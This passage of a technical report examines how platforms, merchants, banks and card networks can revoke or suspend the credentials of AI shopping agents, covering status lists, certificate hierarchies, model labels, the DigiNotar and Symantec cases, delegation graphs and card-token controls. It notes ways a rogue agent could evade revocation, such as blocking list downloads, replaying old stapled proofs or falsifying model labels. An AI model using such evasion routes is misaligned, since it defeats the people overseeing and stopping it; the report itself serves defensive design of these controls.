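Suppose an agent is buying a $100 pair of shoes, and refusing an honest agent costs the user $1 in delay and annoyance. Refusing is then the better choice if p, the chance that the agent has been revoked, is above 1/101, or about 1%. The right p is the share of revoked agents among failed checks, which may be close to 1 because only someone with a revoked credential has a reason to block the check. Using the share among all agents, which would be far below 1% on an ordinary day, would wrongly favour failing open even for payments.

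Payments should therefore fail closed. An agent that only reads public prices can do very little damage, so a merchant can let its requests fail open and keep serving such agents during a platform fault. Some reads are riskier, because nobody can take back customer records that a revoked agent has downloaded.

If merchants fail closed, a broken status server stops every honest agent. On the shopping platform, that would hold up as much as $833,000 of purchases an hour. The gap between the list's two time limits can keep sales going through short outages. Suppose the platform signs a new list every five minutes, merchants refresh every five minutes, and each list expires 15 minutes after signing. A merchant's copy is then at most ten minutes old when an outage begins, so sales continue for at least five minutes. An attacker who blocks the downloads can keep using a revoked credential for at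 most 15 minutes after the platform signed its last list before the revocation.

### What a status check reveals

If every merchant runs a live check with the platform before dealing with an agent, the platform can record where the agent goes and when. The wallet and the card network already see purchases, but live checks would also show the platform which shops the agent visited without buying anything. Visiting a pharmacy or a divorce lawyer's website may be more sensitive than buying shoes. The same record would help investigators trace a rogue agent in an emergency, but the platform would have to collect it about everyone beforehand.

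A downloaded list largely answers this objection. A merchant that fetches the status of all 100,000 agents doesn't reveal which one it is checking. Looker and colleagues call this herd privacy, and it improves as the list gets longer. A dishonest issuer could defeat it by giving each credential its own list, or its own web address for the same list. A merchant that sees many agents could notice, because it would have to download a list for nearly every agent.

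Status lists can also leak private information. A merchant can record an agent's position on the list and keep checking its status long after the sale. Two merchants can compare positions and discover that they served the same agent. Anyone who downloads the list regularly can estimate how many credentials the issuer revokes. Looker and colleagues recommend random positions, decoy entries and batches of single-use credentials, each with its own position. They also caution that a "suspended" status reveals more than an "invalid" one. The platform will probably still want suspension so that it can restore credentials after a false alarm.

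The other solution is for the party presenting the credential to supply the proof. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches a recent signed answer about its own certificate and sends it to the browser, so the browser never contacts the certificate authority. A certificate could also include an instruction, Must-Staple, for browsers to refuse the website if the answer was missing. Must-Staple failed to win wide browser support, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, and popular web servers implemented stapling in ways that risked taking websites offline. Stapling is still risky to depend on even if, as a critic on Let's Encrypt's forum argues in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, operators who set it up badly are solely to blame.

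An agent could staple too, by attaching a recent signed status list to its request. After a revocation, a rogue agent would keep attaching the last list that showed it as valid, so the lists would have to expire within minutes and merchants would have to refuse requests without an unexpired list.

### The methods compared

The loads for the shopping platform assume 100,000 agents, 10,000 merchants and 100 shop visits per agent a day.

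| Method | Delay after the issuer revokes | Load | What the issuer learns | When the verifier is offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRLs and CRLite | Until the next update; every 12 hours for CRLite | 300 MB for all CRLs; 300 kB a day per user for CRLite | With CRLs, who downloads the list; with CRLite, nothing about the user's visits | The verifier relies on its stored copy |
| Status list with a 15-minute cache | Up to 15 minutes, or 30 if the issuer also publishes only every 15 minutes | 11 downloads a second | Which merchants download the list | The stored copy works until it expires; the merchant should then refuse |
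| OCSP | Until stored answers expire | More than 140,000 requests a second at Let's Encrypt | Which website a visitor opens, and from which internet address | Browsers generally accepted the certificate |
| Introspection at every use | Almost none | 116 questions a second | Where and when the agent uses its credential | The verifier has to fail open or closed |
| Stapled status | Until the attached proof expires | One download per agent for each new proof | Nothing about which merchants the agent visits | The attached proof works until it expires |
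| Shared Signals and CAEP | Delivery time, if the message arrives | One message per merchant for each event | Which merchants have a stream | The verifier keeps accepting, unless it treats silence as a fault |

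## Revoking every agent of one model or platform at once

A platform that publishes its own status list can revoke all 100,000 of its agents in one step by setting every bit to 1. But if the fault lies in a model that 20 platforms use, all 20 have to do this. And a thief who has the platform's signing key can make credentials that don't point to any list. In both cases, verifiers need to recognise the whole class of credentials and refuse it.

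### A hierarchy of signing keys

One way to define a class of agents is by the key that signed their credentials. Suppose an industry body holds a root key, and every merchant stores the public half. The industry body uses the root key to sign a certificate for the platform's key. The platform uses its own key to sign a certificate for each model version it runs, and that version's key is used to sign the credentials of individual agents. A merchant checks the three signatures from the agent up to the root and confirms that nobody has revoked any certificate in the chain.

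To stop every agent on one model version, the platform revokes that version's certificate. Every credential below it then fails, including any that a thief secretly made with the version's key. The root's owner can revoke the whole platform's certificate in the same way, even without the platform's cooperation. This works only if merchants check the status of every level. A merchant that checks only the agent's own credential will keep accepting it.

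Microsoft offers a hierarchy of this kind in Entra Agent ID, an extension of the system many companies use to manage staff accounts. Every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, and disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, so they can't get new access tokens. Tokens they already hold may still work until they expire.

The drawback is that a thief can take over the whole class through the blueprint. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), by the monitoring and security company Datadog, explains that the blueprint is the only place to add a credential for its agents. Anyone who can add one there can act as any of those agents, in every organisation that uses the blueprint. Datadog gives the limit as 250 agents per blueprint in each organisation. If the invented platform kept all its agents in one organisation, it would need 400 blueprints and 400 steps to disable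 them all.

An administrator can instead apply one policy that blocks every agent identity in the organisation. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* notes that some agents made with earlier versions of its tools have ordinary application accounts and no agent identity. The policy would presumably miss them.

### Labels that verifiers can filter

The alternative is to record each agent's class in its credential. South suggests adding the agent's model, provider and version to its identity. To stop a model, an authorized party sends merchants a rule such as "refuse model X, version 3.2". The rule stays the same length however many agents it covers. Merchants need software that applies such rules, and they must agree beforehand whose rules to follow.

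A credential's model label can become out of date if the platform moves a running agent to a newer model or sends its easy requests to a cheaper one. Short credential lifetimes limit this error if the issuer updates the label at every renewal. The label on a five-minute access token, for example, is then never more than five minutes out of date.

Labels are no defence against a stolen signing key, because the thief can write any label. The hierarchy is better in that case. It is worse at stopping a model that many platforms share, because a tree puts each agent on a single branch. Suppose 20 platforms each run the same five models:

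| Order | Certificates to revoke if platforms sit above models | Certificates to revoke if models sit above platforms | Rules to send if credentials have labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one platform | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Stop one model | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop one model on one platform | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the certificate tree has platforms at the top, 20 companies have to revoke a certificate to stop a model everywhere, and its agents can keep operating until the slowest company acts. If models are at the top, every model developer has to certify every platform, which would give developers a say over who may sell agents. An agent that plans with one model and gives routine steps to another doesn't fit naturally in either tree, but a label can list both models.

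A sensible design therefore uses the hierarchy to revoke a platform's agents and uses labels to revoke a model's agents. Microsoft's blueprints do only part of this. Microsoft lists the publisher, but not the model, among the properties that a blueprint's agents share, so an administrator who wants to stop one model needs a separate record of which blueprints use it.

### Why open-weight models are hard to label

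Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The model label is then only a claim by the operator, and an operator whose model is about to lose access has a reason to change the label. The operator may also have retrained the model, making it unclear whether it still belongs to the class being revoked.

When a model's developer hosts it, the developer can confirm which model an agent is calling. If the agent's operator runs the model instead, there may be no outside party who can confirm this. Identity systems such as SPIFFE can verify a running program's identity, but South points out that they depend on knowledge and control of the computers it runs on. A merchant has neither when the agent runs on someone else's machines.

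During an emergency, merchants could refuse every agent whose model label is self-declared. This would stop operators who lie about their model, but also everyone who honestly runs an unaffected open-weight model. Without this rule, a model filter catches only agents whose operators label them truthfully.

### DigiNotar, removed within days

Web browsers have withdrawn whole classes of credentials before. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers worldwide accepted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the case, traces the first breach of DigiNotar's network to June 17, 2011. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for google.com. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic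 from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

The google.com certificate became public on August 28. Microsoft removed two DigiNotar root certificates from its list of trusted authorities the next day, according to Forstrom's *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (2011). Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), dated September 2, announced the complete and permanent removal of DigiNotar. Mozilla's reasons were that DigiNotar had not told it about the false certificates, that nobody knew how many existed, and that attackers were already using them.

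Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates, and the logs were generally stored on those same servers, where Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The software might also have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates onto a false one. Revoking the false certificates one by one was therefore impossible, so the genuine ones had to be revoked too.

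Many of DigiNotar's certificates were good. CIO, a trade magazine, reported that the company had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands. The Dutch vehicle registry used them for automatic connections with the police and insurers, and everyone on those connections had to change certificates at the same time. Microsoft delayed its full block in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, though Dutch users could install it earlier by hand.

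Mozilla at first exempted certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's response team judged them safe. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that judgement, and Mozilla ended the exemption within days. An exemption for one branch of a hierarchy needs evidence the intruder could not have tampered with.

Removing the root also failed to block every DigiNotar certificate. Other authorities had signed some of them, a practice called cross-signing, so a browser could still trace those certificates to a root it trusted. Mozilla (2011) fixed this on September 6 by marking DigiNotar's root and several certificates below it as distrusted. *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (Voss, 2011) describes a similar Microsoft update that blocked six certificates cross-signed by Entrust and GTE. Merchants that accept agents also need to be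 able to block a specific key regardless of who else has signed it, because a key removed from the trusted list can still be accepted through another authority's signature.

### Symantec, phased out over a year

Symantec's certificate business included brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), a public post on January 19, 2017 drew attention to Symantec certificates that broke industry rules. An investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google lost confidence in Symantec's whole system but did not describe an attack in progress.

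Google and others agreed on a plan at the end of July 2017. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Chrome carried it out:

1. Chrome 65 refused certificates that Symantec's old system had issued after December 1, 2017, which ended the supply of new ones.
2. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, refused those issued before June 1, 2016, which Google considered the riskiest.
3. Chrome 70, due in October 2018, refused the rest, starting with a small percentage of users and reaching all of them over several weeks.

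Google exempted a few authorities that held certificates under Symantec's roots but had independent operators and audits.

The pace was slow partly because so many sites were affected. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular websites, or about 35,000 sites, still used certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October the share was still well over 1%, and Mozilla (2018) postponed the last phase of its plan to reject them, even though DigiCert was offering free replacements.

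Each day of delay in blocking DigiNotar exposed more people to interception, whereas blocking Symantec immediately would certainly have caused disruption to prevent a harm that might not occur. Waiting meant that browsers kept accepting the riskiest Symantec certificates for seven months after Google announced the plan.

A platform with sloppy controls but no active fault could get the same treatment as Symantec. Merchants would refuse its new agents first, then the riskiest group, then the rest. The schedule could be much shorter, because software can renew an agent's credentials without waiting for thousands of website owners to act. Each credential would need a reliable issue date. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla warned in 2011 that an intruder who had made a signing certificate could forge the dates.

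### Agents with more than one source of authority

Cross-signing gave some DigiNotar certificates two parents. Agents can have several parents too, because two agents may both give work to the same specialist.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority when one parent withdraws. They draw the agents as a graph G in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first has delegated authority to the second. Authority starts at a root, such as the user or company in charge. If reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from a root by following arrows, then withdrawing the link e should revoke

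T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

The backslash means "except", so T(e) contains the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. These are the agents whose every path to a root used e.

For example, the root might authorise a clothes-shopping agent (A) and a gift-shopping agent (B), which both authorise a price checker (C), which in turn authorises a helper (D). If A withdraws its link to C, all four agents still have authority because root → B → C → D is intact, so T(e) is empty and no agent should be revoked. A cascade that starts at C would over-revoke by removing both C and D, and B would lose its price checker for no reason.

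In another example, the agents form a single chain, root → A → C → D, but D belongs to a different organisation. When A withdraws its link to C, only A can still be reached, so T(e) contains C and D. If A's organisation can see only its own agents, its cascade revokes C and misses D. Under-revocation like this is the more dangerous error because D keeps working with authority it no longer has.

A system can also miss revocations when two withdrawals happen at once. Suppose A and B both authorise C, and both withdraw at the same moment. Neither withdrawal revokes C on its own, because the other authorisation is still in place. A system that calculates the two results separately and combines them will therefore leave C active, although C has no authority left. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations they tried.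 Removing all the withdrawn links before calculating prevents the error. Handling them one after another also works, as long as each calculation starts from the updated graph.

### How common shared agents are

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents, and in 8 an agent was shared across organisations. They then replayed the recorded delegations and withdrew 1,960 links one at a time. An ordinary cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of the withdrawals. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

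Liu and colleagues chose the workflows, so the result of 13 of 25 applies to their test set, not to the agents that companies use. Running each cell 20 times adds nothing to that estimate because the runs were deterministic. VERA's perfect score in the replay was predictable, since its own definition served as the correct answer. A replay can't show how often people withdraw authority in practice, or how long notice of a withdrawal takes to reach another organisation, because it assumes that the notice has arrived.

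Code from outside the project gives some support. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained an agent with several parents. But 29 of the graphs had loops, which the method cannot handle directly. Of the 18 without loops, 8 contained an agent with several parents.

VERA also relies on signed records of delegation. The organisation that delegates signs each link, and the one that receives it signs a list of all the links its agent has accepted, so nobody can make an agent look unauthorised by hiding one of its parents. An organisation can defeat this protection by signing contradictory records. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took 0.46 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of agents, so 100,000 agents would take about 23 seconds. That is acceptable compared with a 15-minute status list.

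### When to revoke too much

VERA's rule is wrong when the agent itself is the reason for the revocation, as with a faulty model. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent or organisation is appropriate in other cases, such as a stolen key. For a faulty model, the calculation should first remove every agent that runs on it, then revoke any others left without a path to a root. If C runs on the faulty model, D stops too. If only A does, C keeps its path to a root through B, but someone should still cancel the work that A has already sent to C.

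Revoking every agent of one model or platform makes sense when nobody can separate the bad agents from the good ones in time. A commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar post objected that removing DigiNotar punished many innocent certificate holders. Veditz replied that leaving it in place endangered many times more people than removing it would harm.

On the invented platform, with the same costs as for a failed status check ($100 for a bad purchase, $1 for a delay), the threshold is again about 1%, so stopping all 100,000 agents is cheaper than leaving them running if more than about 990 of them are faulty. If the fault is in a model they all use, more than 990 could easily be faulty. But the $1 figure is for agents that buy shoes. A delay could cost far more for an agent that orders medicine or keeps a vehicle registry running, and that would raise the threshold.

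Overly broad blocks could also cause the next emergency block to miss more agents. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities might push teams to build agents under generic application accounts, which makes the agents harder to tell apart from other software.

### Restoring the innocent agents

An operator that has to stop unaffected agents along with faulty ones should suspend them if it can. If credentials carry model and version labels, the operator can restore the unaffected agents by narrowing the rule. If investigators trace the fault to version 3.2, the operator can change "refuse model X" to "refuse model X, version 3.2", and agents on other versions can resume with their existing credentials. In a certificate hierarchy, revoking a platform's certificate is permanent, so the platform needs a new certificate and has to reissue the credentials below it. Some users may also have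 to approve their agents again.

In an emergency, disabling a blueprint in Microsoft's system is a better first step than deleting it. Disabling leaves the blueprint's agents in place, and an administrator can reverse it. Deleting the blueprint starts a cleanup that also deletes its agents, and Microsoft says this can begin hours or days later. Administrators have 30 days to restore what they deleted, but after the cleanup they must restore each agent individually because restoring the blueprint doesn't bring the agents back.

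Before an emergency, administrators can run Microsoft's blocking policies in report-only mode, which shows what a block would do without enforcing it. They could use the results to list the legitimate agents to restore first. With a delegation record like VERA's, they could also add shared agents that have a path to a root outside the faulty class. The platform could then restore agents in small batches, much as Chrome phased in its last Symantec block, and pause if the fault reappears.

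## Suspending and deleting the card tokens issued to agents

Card tokens are easier to withdraw than the other credentials in the shoe purchase. The token service provider has to translate the token back into a card number at every payment, so one change in its records stops the token at every merchant, and merchants don't need a status list. Withdrawing many tokens at once is harder, because the published controls suit a customer who has lost her phone, and most of them stop one token at a time.

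### How a card token works

EMVCo, which the large card networks own jointly, publishes the standard for card tokens. A party that asks for tokens, such as a wallet, a merchant or an agent platform, is a token requestor. The token service provider registers each requestor and gives it an ID. A card token then goes through six steps:

1. The requestor sends the user's card number to the token service provider, which checks whether the card is eligible. In Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, this is the Tokenize request.
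2. The card issuer may check that the person is really the cardholder. With a Visa card, she might enter a code from a text message or confirm in her banking app.
3. The provider creates the token and records its link to the card number in a database, the token vault.
4. The provider limits where the token works. It can tie the token to one device, one merchant or one kind of use, as EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024) explains, which makes a stolen token less valuable.
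5. For each purchase, the requestor obtains a cryptogram, a one-time code that accompanies the token to the merchant and across the network.
6. The provider checks the token and supplies the real card number, and the card issuer approves or declines the payment.

EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) gives an example from the authentication of an online shopper, in which the provider checks the token's status, the requestor's ID and whether the cryptogram is genuine. A suspension works by changing the token's status.

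If the platform suspends the shoe buyer's card token at 2:00 a.m. and her agent tries to pay at 2:01, the merchant sends the payment request and gets a decline. A helper agent with a copy of the token fails too, because the vault, not the copy, holds the token's status. The buyer can still pay with her plastic card, since suspending a token doesn't suspend the card.

The exposure window is therefore the same for almost every merchant. It lasts until the token service provider receives the order and updates the vault, although a few kinds of payment can still go through after a suspension.

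### Who can suspend, resume and delete

Visa and Mastercard each say that card issuers can send all four commands to their token services, the Visa Token Service and the Mastercard Digital Enablement Service (MDES). Token requestors use separate interfaces. Mastercard directs wallets and merchants to its token requestor interface to suspend, resume and delete tokens.

"In principle" in the table means EMVCo's model allows the command but the networks' developer documents don't describe it. For example, EMVCo lets a token service provider maintain its own vault. A network wouldn't need a public interface to do that, so it may be able to even if it doesn't publish one.

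| Command | Cardholder | Card issuer | Token requestor | Network | What the merchant sees | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | By passing the identity check | Yes | In principle | In principle | Payments start to work | Yes, by suspending |
| Suspend | Through the bank or wallet | Yes | Yes | In principle | New payments fail | Yes |
| Resume | Through the bank or wallet | Yes | Yes | In principle | Payments work again | Yes, by suspending again |
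| Delete | Through the bank or wallet | Yes | Yes | In principle | New payments fail | No; the user needs a new token |

Several parties can suspend the same Mastercard token at once, and each can normally lift only its own suspension. Suppose the example platform suspends all 100,000 of its tokens, and one bank separately suspends the 200 that belong to its customers. When the platform lifts its suspension, those 200 stay suspended until the bank lifts its own. This is a good safeguard because an intruder who takes over the platform can't lift the bank's suspension.

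Mastercard lets only the card issuer and the token requestor suspend tokens that a merchant or platform keeps on file, so the user has to ask one of them. Apple Pay lets the card issuer lift a suspension that the cardholder imposed. That would be a poor rule for agents, since a bank could restart an agent that its user had deliberately stopped.

An intermediary may offer fewer commands than the card network does. Gr4vy, a payments software company, supports suspending and resuming tokens only for Visa cards. A platform that relied on Gr4vy might be unable to suspend its Mastercard tokens quickly, although Mastercard allows suspension.

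Suspension should usually come before deletion. In EMVCo's example of a lost phone, the card issuer first suspends the token and deletes it only when the phone is clearly gone. Similarly, an agent platform could suspend a token when it suspects that an unauthorized party has it, and delete the token once it has confirmed this.

Mastercard's delete command does not always deactivate a token. If a bank sets the command's DeleteFromConsumerApp option to "true", Mastercard removes the token from the device or requestor but keeps it active in MDES so that existing subscriptions continue. The user could no longer see the token, but a merchant with a subscription could still charge it. In an emergency, the bank needs to set the option to "false".

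A bank can also block the whole card. Mastercard's *Change a Token Status*, which covers a service that runs card systems for banks, describes how the system automatically changes the status of every token linked to a card when the card's status changes. Blocking the card stops the agent even if nobody knows which token it uses, but it also stops the user's phone payments and subscriptions. EMVCo knows of no case in which a change to a token changes the card.

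Merchants learn little when an agent's token is suspended or deleted. J.P. Morgan's *Token lifecycle management* describes notices to merchants when a token's state changes, and EMVCo allows token requestors to pass such notices on. These help a shop that stores a customer's token for repeat orders, but a shop dealing with the agent for the first time probably sees an ordinary decline and may invite the agent to try another card.

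### What Visa Intelligent Commerce adds

Platforms can join Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for payments by AI agents, in two ways. An agent provider can connect directly with its own token requestor ID, or a company called an agent enabler can connect on behalf of several providers, which then don't have requestor IDs of their own.

A purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The user adds her card, and her bank verifies her if necessary. Visa creates an agent-specific card token and gives the platform a reference to it.
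2. She sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone or computer that she unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint.
3. She approves an instruction with the passkey. Visa stores it with a description, a spending limit and an end time, and returns an instruction ID.
4. When the agent is ready to buy, the platform uses that ID to request payment credentials. Visa returns the card token and a cryptogram.
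5. The agent pays the merchant, and the platform reports the result to Visa.

The platform only has to store the reference, not the 16-digit token. If a thief copies the platform's database, the references are of little use without the platform's keys for connecting to Visa.

Visa stores the instruction, so the platform can change or cancel it. AP2's core specification doesn't provide for doing either with a signed mandate. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), written for merchants that run shopping agents on their own websites, requires the identifier from the user's passkey check when a merchant cancels an instruction, but not when it creates one. This is reasonable protection against someone else cancelling an order, but a platform that wants to cancel 100,000 instructions at 3 a.m. can't wait for every user to complete a passkey check. Unless Visa accepts verification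 data from an earlier check, the platform would do better to suspend the tokens.

Visa promises some controls that go beyond these working steps. Its overview of the programme describes tokens that only the agent can use, and checks that the merchant's payment request matches the amount and merchant the agent asked for. If the checks work, a rogue agent couldn't use a token issued for a $100 pair of shoes to buy a $2,000 television from another merchant. But the overview also states that a way of matching the two sets of merchant identifiers "must be available", and describes the product as still in development and deployment, with some features only potential. A platform should test the merchant check before relying on it to limit losses.

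The rollout is also at different stages. Visa released its developer guide for the pilot in September 2025, and the December edition still describes the passkey service as a pilot that may contain bugs. In the guide's workflow, the user picks the product and the card before the agent pays, so it doesn't cover purchases made while the user is asleep. Under Visa's newer guidance for platforms, only approved participants can get live access, after going through a test environment and a certification stage. If a user's passkey setup fails, participants can't create instructions for that user unless Visa has approved an exception.

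### Removing an agent from Visa's registry

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, merchants check an agent's signature by rebuilding the signed text from the request they received, then verifying the signature with the agent's public key. If a signed part of the request changed on the way, the rebuilt text will differ and the check will fail.

Removing the key from the directory affects only merchants that check the directory, and the card token keeps working. Removal may have a wider effect in Visa Intelligent Commerce, where participants have to join the Visa Agent Registry Service so that Visa itself can validate their agents' signatures when they request payment credentials. If Visa removed an agent from the registry, validation should fail and the agent should get no more cryptograms, whatever the merchant does. This is an inference from the registry's stated purpose, because Visa's instructions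 cover registration but not removal. Credentials the agent had already collected might still work.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard announced its equivalent, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Agents have to register with Mastercard before they can pay, and they pay with Agentic Tokens, which build on Mastercard's existing card tokens.

Agentic Tokens probably follow the ordinary MDES rules, in which case banks and platforms can suspend and delete them in the ways already described. MDES sorts tokens into those stored in a secure chip, cloud-based tokens and card-on-file tokens. It has no separate type for agents, so a bank would probably have to identify its customers' agent tokens by the requestor's ID.

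Two other MDES features would suit agents. A card issuer can set spending rules for a single token after authenticating the cardholder. The platform's users could approve a low spending limit when they first connect an agent, which would reduce the damage from a fast fault better than any suspension could. MDES also records whether certain cloud-based tokens can generate cryptograms. If a token is blocked from doing so, the cardholder has to authenticate before it can generate another cryptogram. This block would be gentler than suspension for an agent suspected of a minor fault, because honest users could clear it themselves.

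### Stopping one user's agent

Both networks document how to stop the card token of a single agent. Suppose the user wakes up to find that her agent has bought three pairs of shoes. The platform can suspend the token itself if it is the token requestor. If it doesn't answer, she can call her bank. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* sets out what the bank does when a customer has lost her phone, and the same steps would work for an agent:

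1. The user gives the last four digits of her card number.
2. The bank's employee looks up the card and gets a reference for every token linked to it.
3. The employee sends a suspend command with the reference of the agent's token.
4. Mastercard confirms that it has suspended the token, and the bank tells the user.

In the third step, the employee must pick the right token. The card may have one token for the user's phone, another for a streaming service and a third for the agent. The results include the requestor's legal name, but this may be a company the user has never heard of. Mastercard can also supply the name that consumers see if the bank has arranged this beforehand, as banks that expect calls about agents should.

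The command needs the token's reference, a reason, and the employee's ID, name and organisation. The possible reasons are a lost device, a stolen device, fraudulent transactions and "other". A case where an agent misunderstood its instructions involves no lost or stolen device and, strictly, no fraud, so it belongs under "other". Banks could use the comment field to record that an agent was involved, which would help them notice if many customers reported the same platform.

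Mastercard's confirmation is more useful than the success response in Parecki's proposal for access tokens, because that response means only that revocation has begun. But neither Mastercard's published steps nor Visa's instructions for agent platforms include a time limit. Enfuce, which runs card systems for banks, promises in *token lifecycle management via API* that changes appear in the user's wallet "in real-time", but gives no figure. The command probably takes seconds, while the phone call before it probably takes much longer.

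If the user has several agents on one platform, they may share a card token, and suspending the token would stop them all. To stop only the shoe purchase, she could cancel the instruction for it with her passkey.

### Stopping every agent on one platform

Neither Visa's instructions for agent platforms nor Mastercard's interface for card issuers includes a command to suspend all tokens with a given requestor ID. Such a command would be the obvious one to use in an emergency, because every card token the invented platform requests has the platform's ID. Mastercard's suspend command takes one token reference at a time. Mastercard's interface also has a search by requestor ID, but it returns the requestor's name, not its tokens. To find the tokens, a bank has to search by card or another identifier, and can use the requestor ID only to filter the results. A bank with three million cards and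 no list of the platform's tokens would have to run three million searches.

The documented method therefore requires the platform to suspend its tokens one at a time, with 100,000 commands. At an assumed ten commands a second, this takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. If each agent spends steadily until its token is suspended, the agents spend about $1.2 million in that time. At 100 commands a second, it takes 17 minutes and they spend about $116,000. The platform may not be allowed to send commands that fast. OpenWay (2021), which sells card software to banks, reports that Mastercard wants banks to use its customer service interface for single tokens, not batches.

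Under the contract terms in Visa's *Token Management Service*, Visa or another network can ask a client to delete any or all of its network tokens, at the network's sole discretion. The client must then make "commercially reasonable efforts" to comply. This is a weak emergency measure because it sets no deadline and depends on the client, which may be the company that has lost control. Deletion may also cover only the client's own copies of the tokens, in which case a copy held by an agent would still work.

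The platform's best first move is to stop requesting payment credentials. In Visa's scheme, each new purchase needs a fresh request, and the platform has to identify itself with its own certificate. If the platform keeps that certificate in a central service, away from the agents, it can switch off the service in one step without waiting for Visa or 100,000 users. The agents can then use only the credentials they have already collected, and the platform can suspend the tokens one by one.

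This fails if a thief has stolen the platform's certificate and keys, because the thief can send requests from elsewhere. The platform then needs the network to refuse its requestor ID. This is technically plausible, since the token service provider already considers the ID when it processes a token. Visa could also stop accepting the stolen certificate, which would cut off new credentials but not tokens already in circulation.

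Banks could help if the network was slow. In EMVCo's authentication example, the token data that reaches the card issuer's system includes the requestor's ID, so a bank could add one rule to refuse every payment request with the platform's ID. If 500 banks issued the users' cards, that would take 500 rules instead of 100,000 suspensions. The rules would also cover tokens that the banks had never listed. But exposure would last until the slowest bank added its rule, and no public document commits the banks to act.

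A requestor ID can also cover too much. If the platform joined through an agent enabler that serves 20 platforms, they all share the enabler's ID, and blocking it would stop the other 19 too. Visa gives enablers a relationship ID for each provider and requires it on every call, so Visa could in principle block just one provider. The same problem arises if the token requestor is a wallet, as it might be in the shoe purchase, because the wallet's ID would also cover people who shop without agents.

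The remedy is to assign separate requestor IDs beforehand. Mastercard notes that one company can have several. A wallet could use one for its ordinary customers and another for agents, and an enabler could ask for one per platform. One ID per model would be less practical, because changing an agent's model would probably mean issuing a new card token. Labels on other credentials are a better way to identify the model.

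A platform should also agree in advance with each network on whom to call, what proof of identity that person will need, and how soon the network will block the ID. Without a published response time, the platform can get one only through a contract.

### Stopping every agent on a network

A fault in a widely used model, or an attack on many platforms at once, might require halting all agent payments. Visa appears to have the label needed to do this, since an enabler must set the requestor type to AI_AGENT when it registers an agent provider. If Visa gives the same type to platforms that connect directly, a single rule could block the tokens of every registered agent without affecting ordinary card payments.

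This is only technically plausible. Visa documents the label as part of registration, not as a way to block payments, and hasn't published a response time for such a block. Mastercard's agent registration could serve the same purpose, but its card-issuer interface has no agent type, so banks would need a list of requestor IDs from Mastercard.

A block on the label would miss any agent that pays by other means. An agent that types the user's real card number into a checkout page doesn't use a card token, and one that uses a shop's stored card pays with the shop's token. Requiring agents to use recognisable tokens would make the networks gatekeepers for agents, and whether to do so is a separate policy choice.

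A network could reduce the harm to honest agents by exempting small payments or certain kinds of merchant. Faulty agents could also use these exemptions, so the network would need to pair each one with a spending limit.

The networks would have to act at the same time. If Visa refused all agents at noon and Mastercard did so at three o'clock, an agent with a token for each could keep buying with the Mastercard token for three hours.

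## Limiting and withdrawing a payment mandate

Suspending a card token leaves the user's mandate in place. If her wallet later gets a new card token, for example because her bank replaced the card, the agent may be able to present the same mandate and start buying again. To end the agent's authority to buy, the user has to withdraw the mandate or wait for it to expire.

### Open and closed mandates

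AP2 has supported purchases in the user's absence since version 0.2, released in April 2026. The user approves an open mandate before leaving, and the agent later signs a final version for one checkout, called a closed mandate. Verifiers receive both. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended.

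Either the user or the platform can sign the open mandate. The user signs with a credential from an issuer that verifiers trust. The platform signs with its own key after the user has confirmed on its trusted surface, and verifiers keep a list of platforms they trust. In an emergency, removing the invented platform from that list would invalidate the platform-signed mandates of all 100,000 of its users at every verifier that updates its copy.

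User credentials have no such shared switch. One user credential can also authorise agents on several platforms, so revoking it to stop one agent would stop the others too.

### Where a verifier could learn of a withdrawal

The shoe purchase goes through these steps, most of which offer a chance to stop it:

1. The user approves the open mandates and leaves.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it. The merchant hasn't seen a mandate yet, so it can't check for a withdrawal.
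3. The agent's key signs the closed mandates. If a separate signing service holds the key, the service can refuse.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet can look for a withdrawal before it releases a card token.
5. The wallet may share the mandates with the card network, which can also refuse.
6. The agent sends the card token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which can check before it starts the payment.
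7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this cart. It is the last verifier in AP2.
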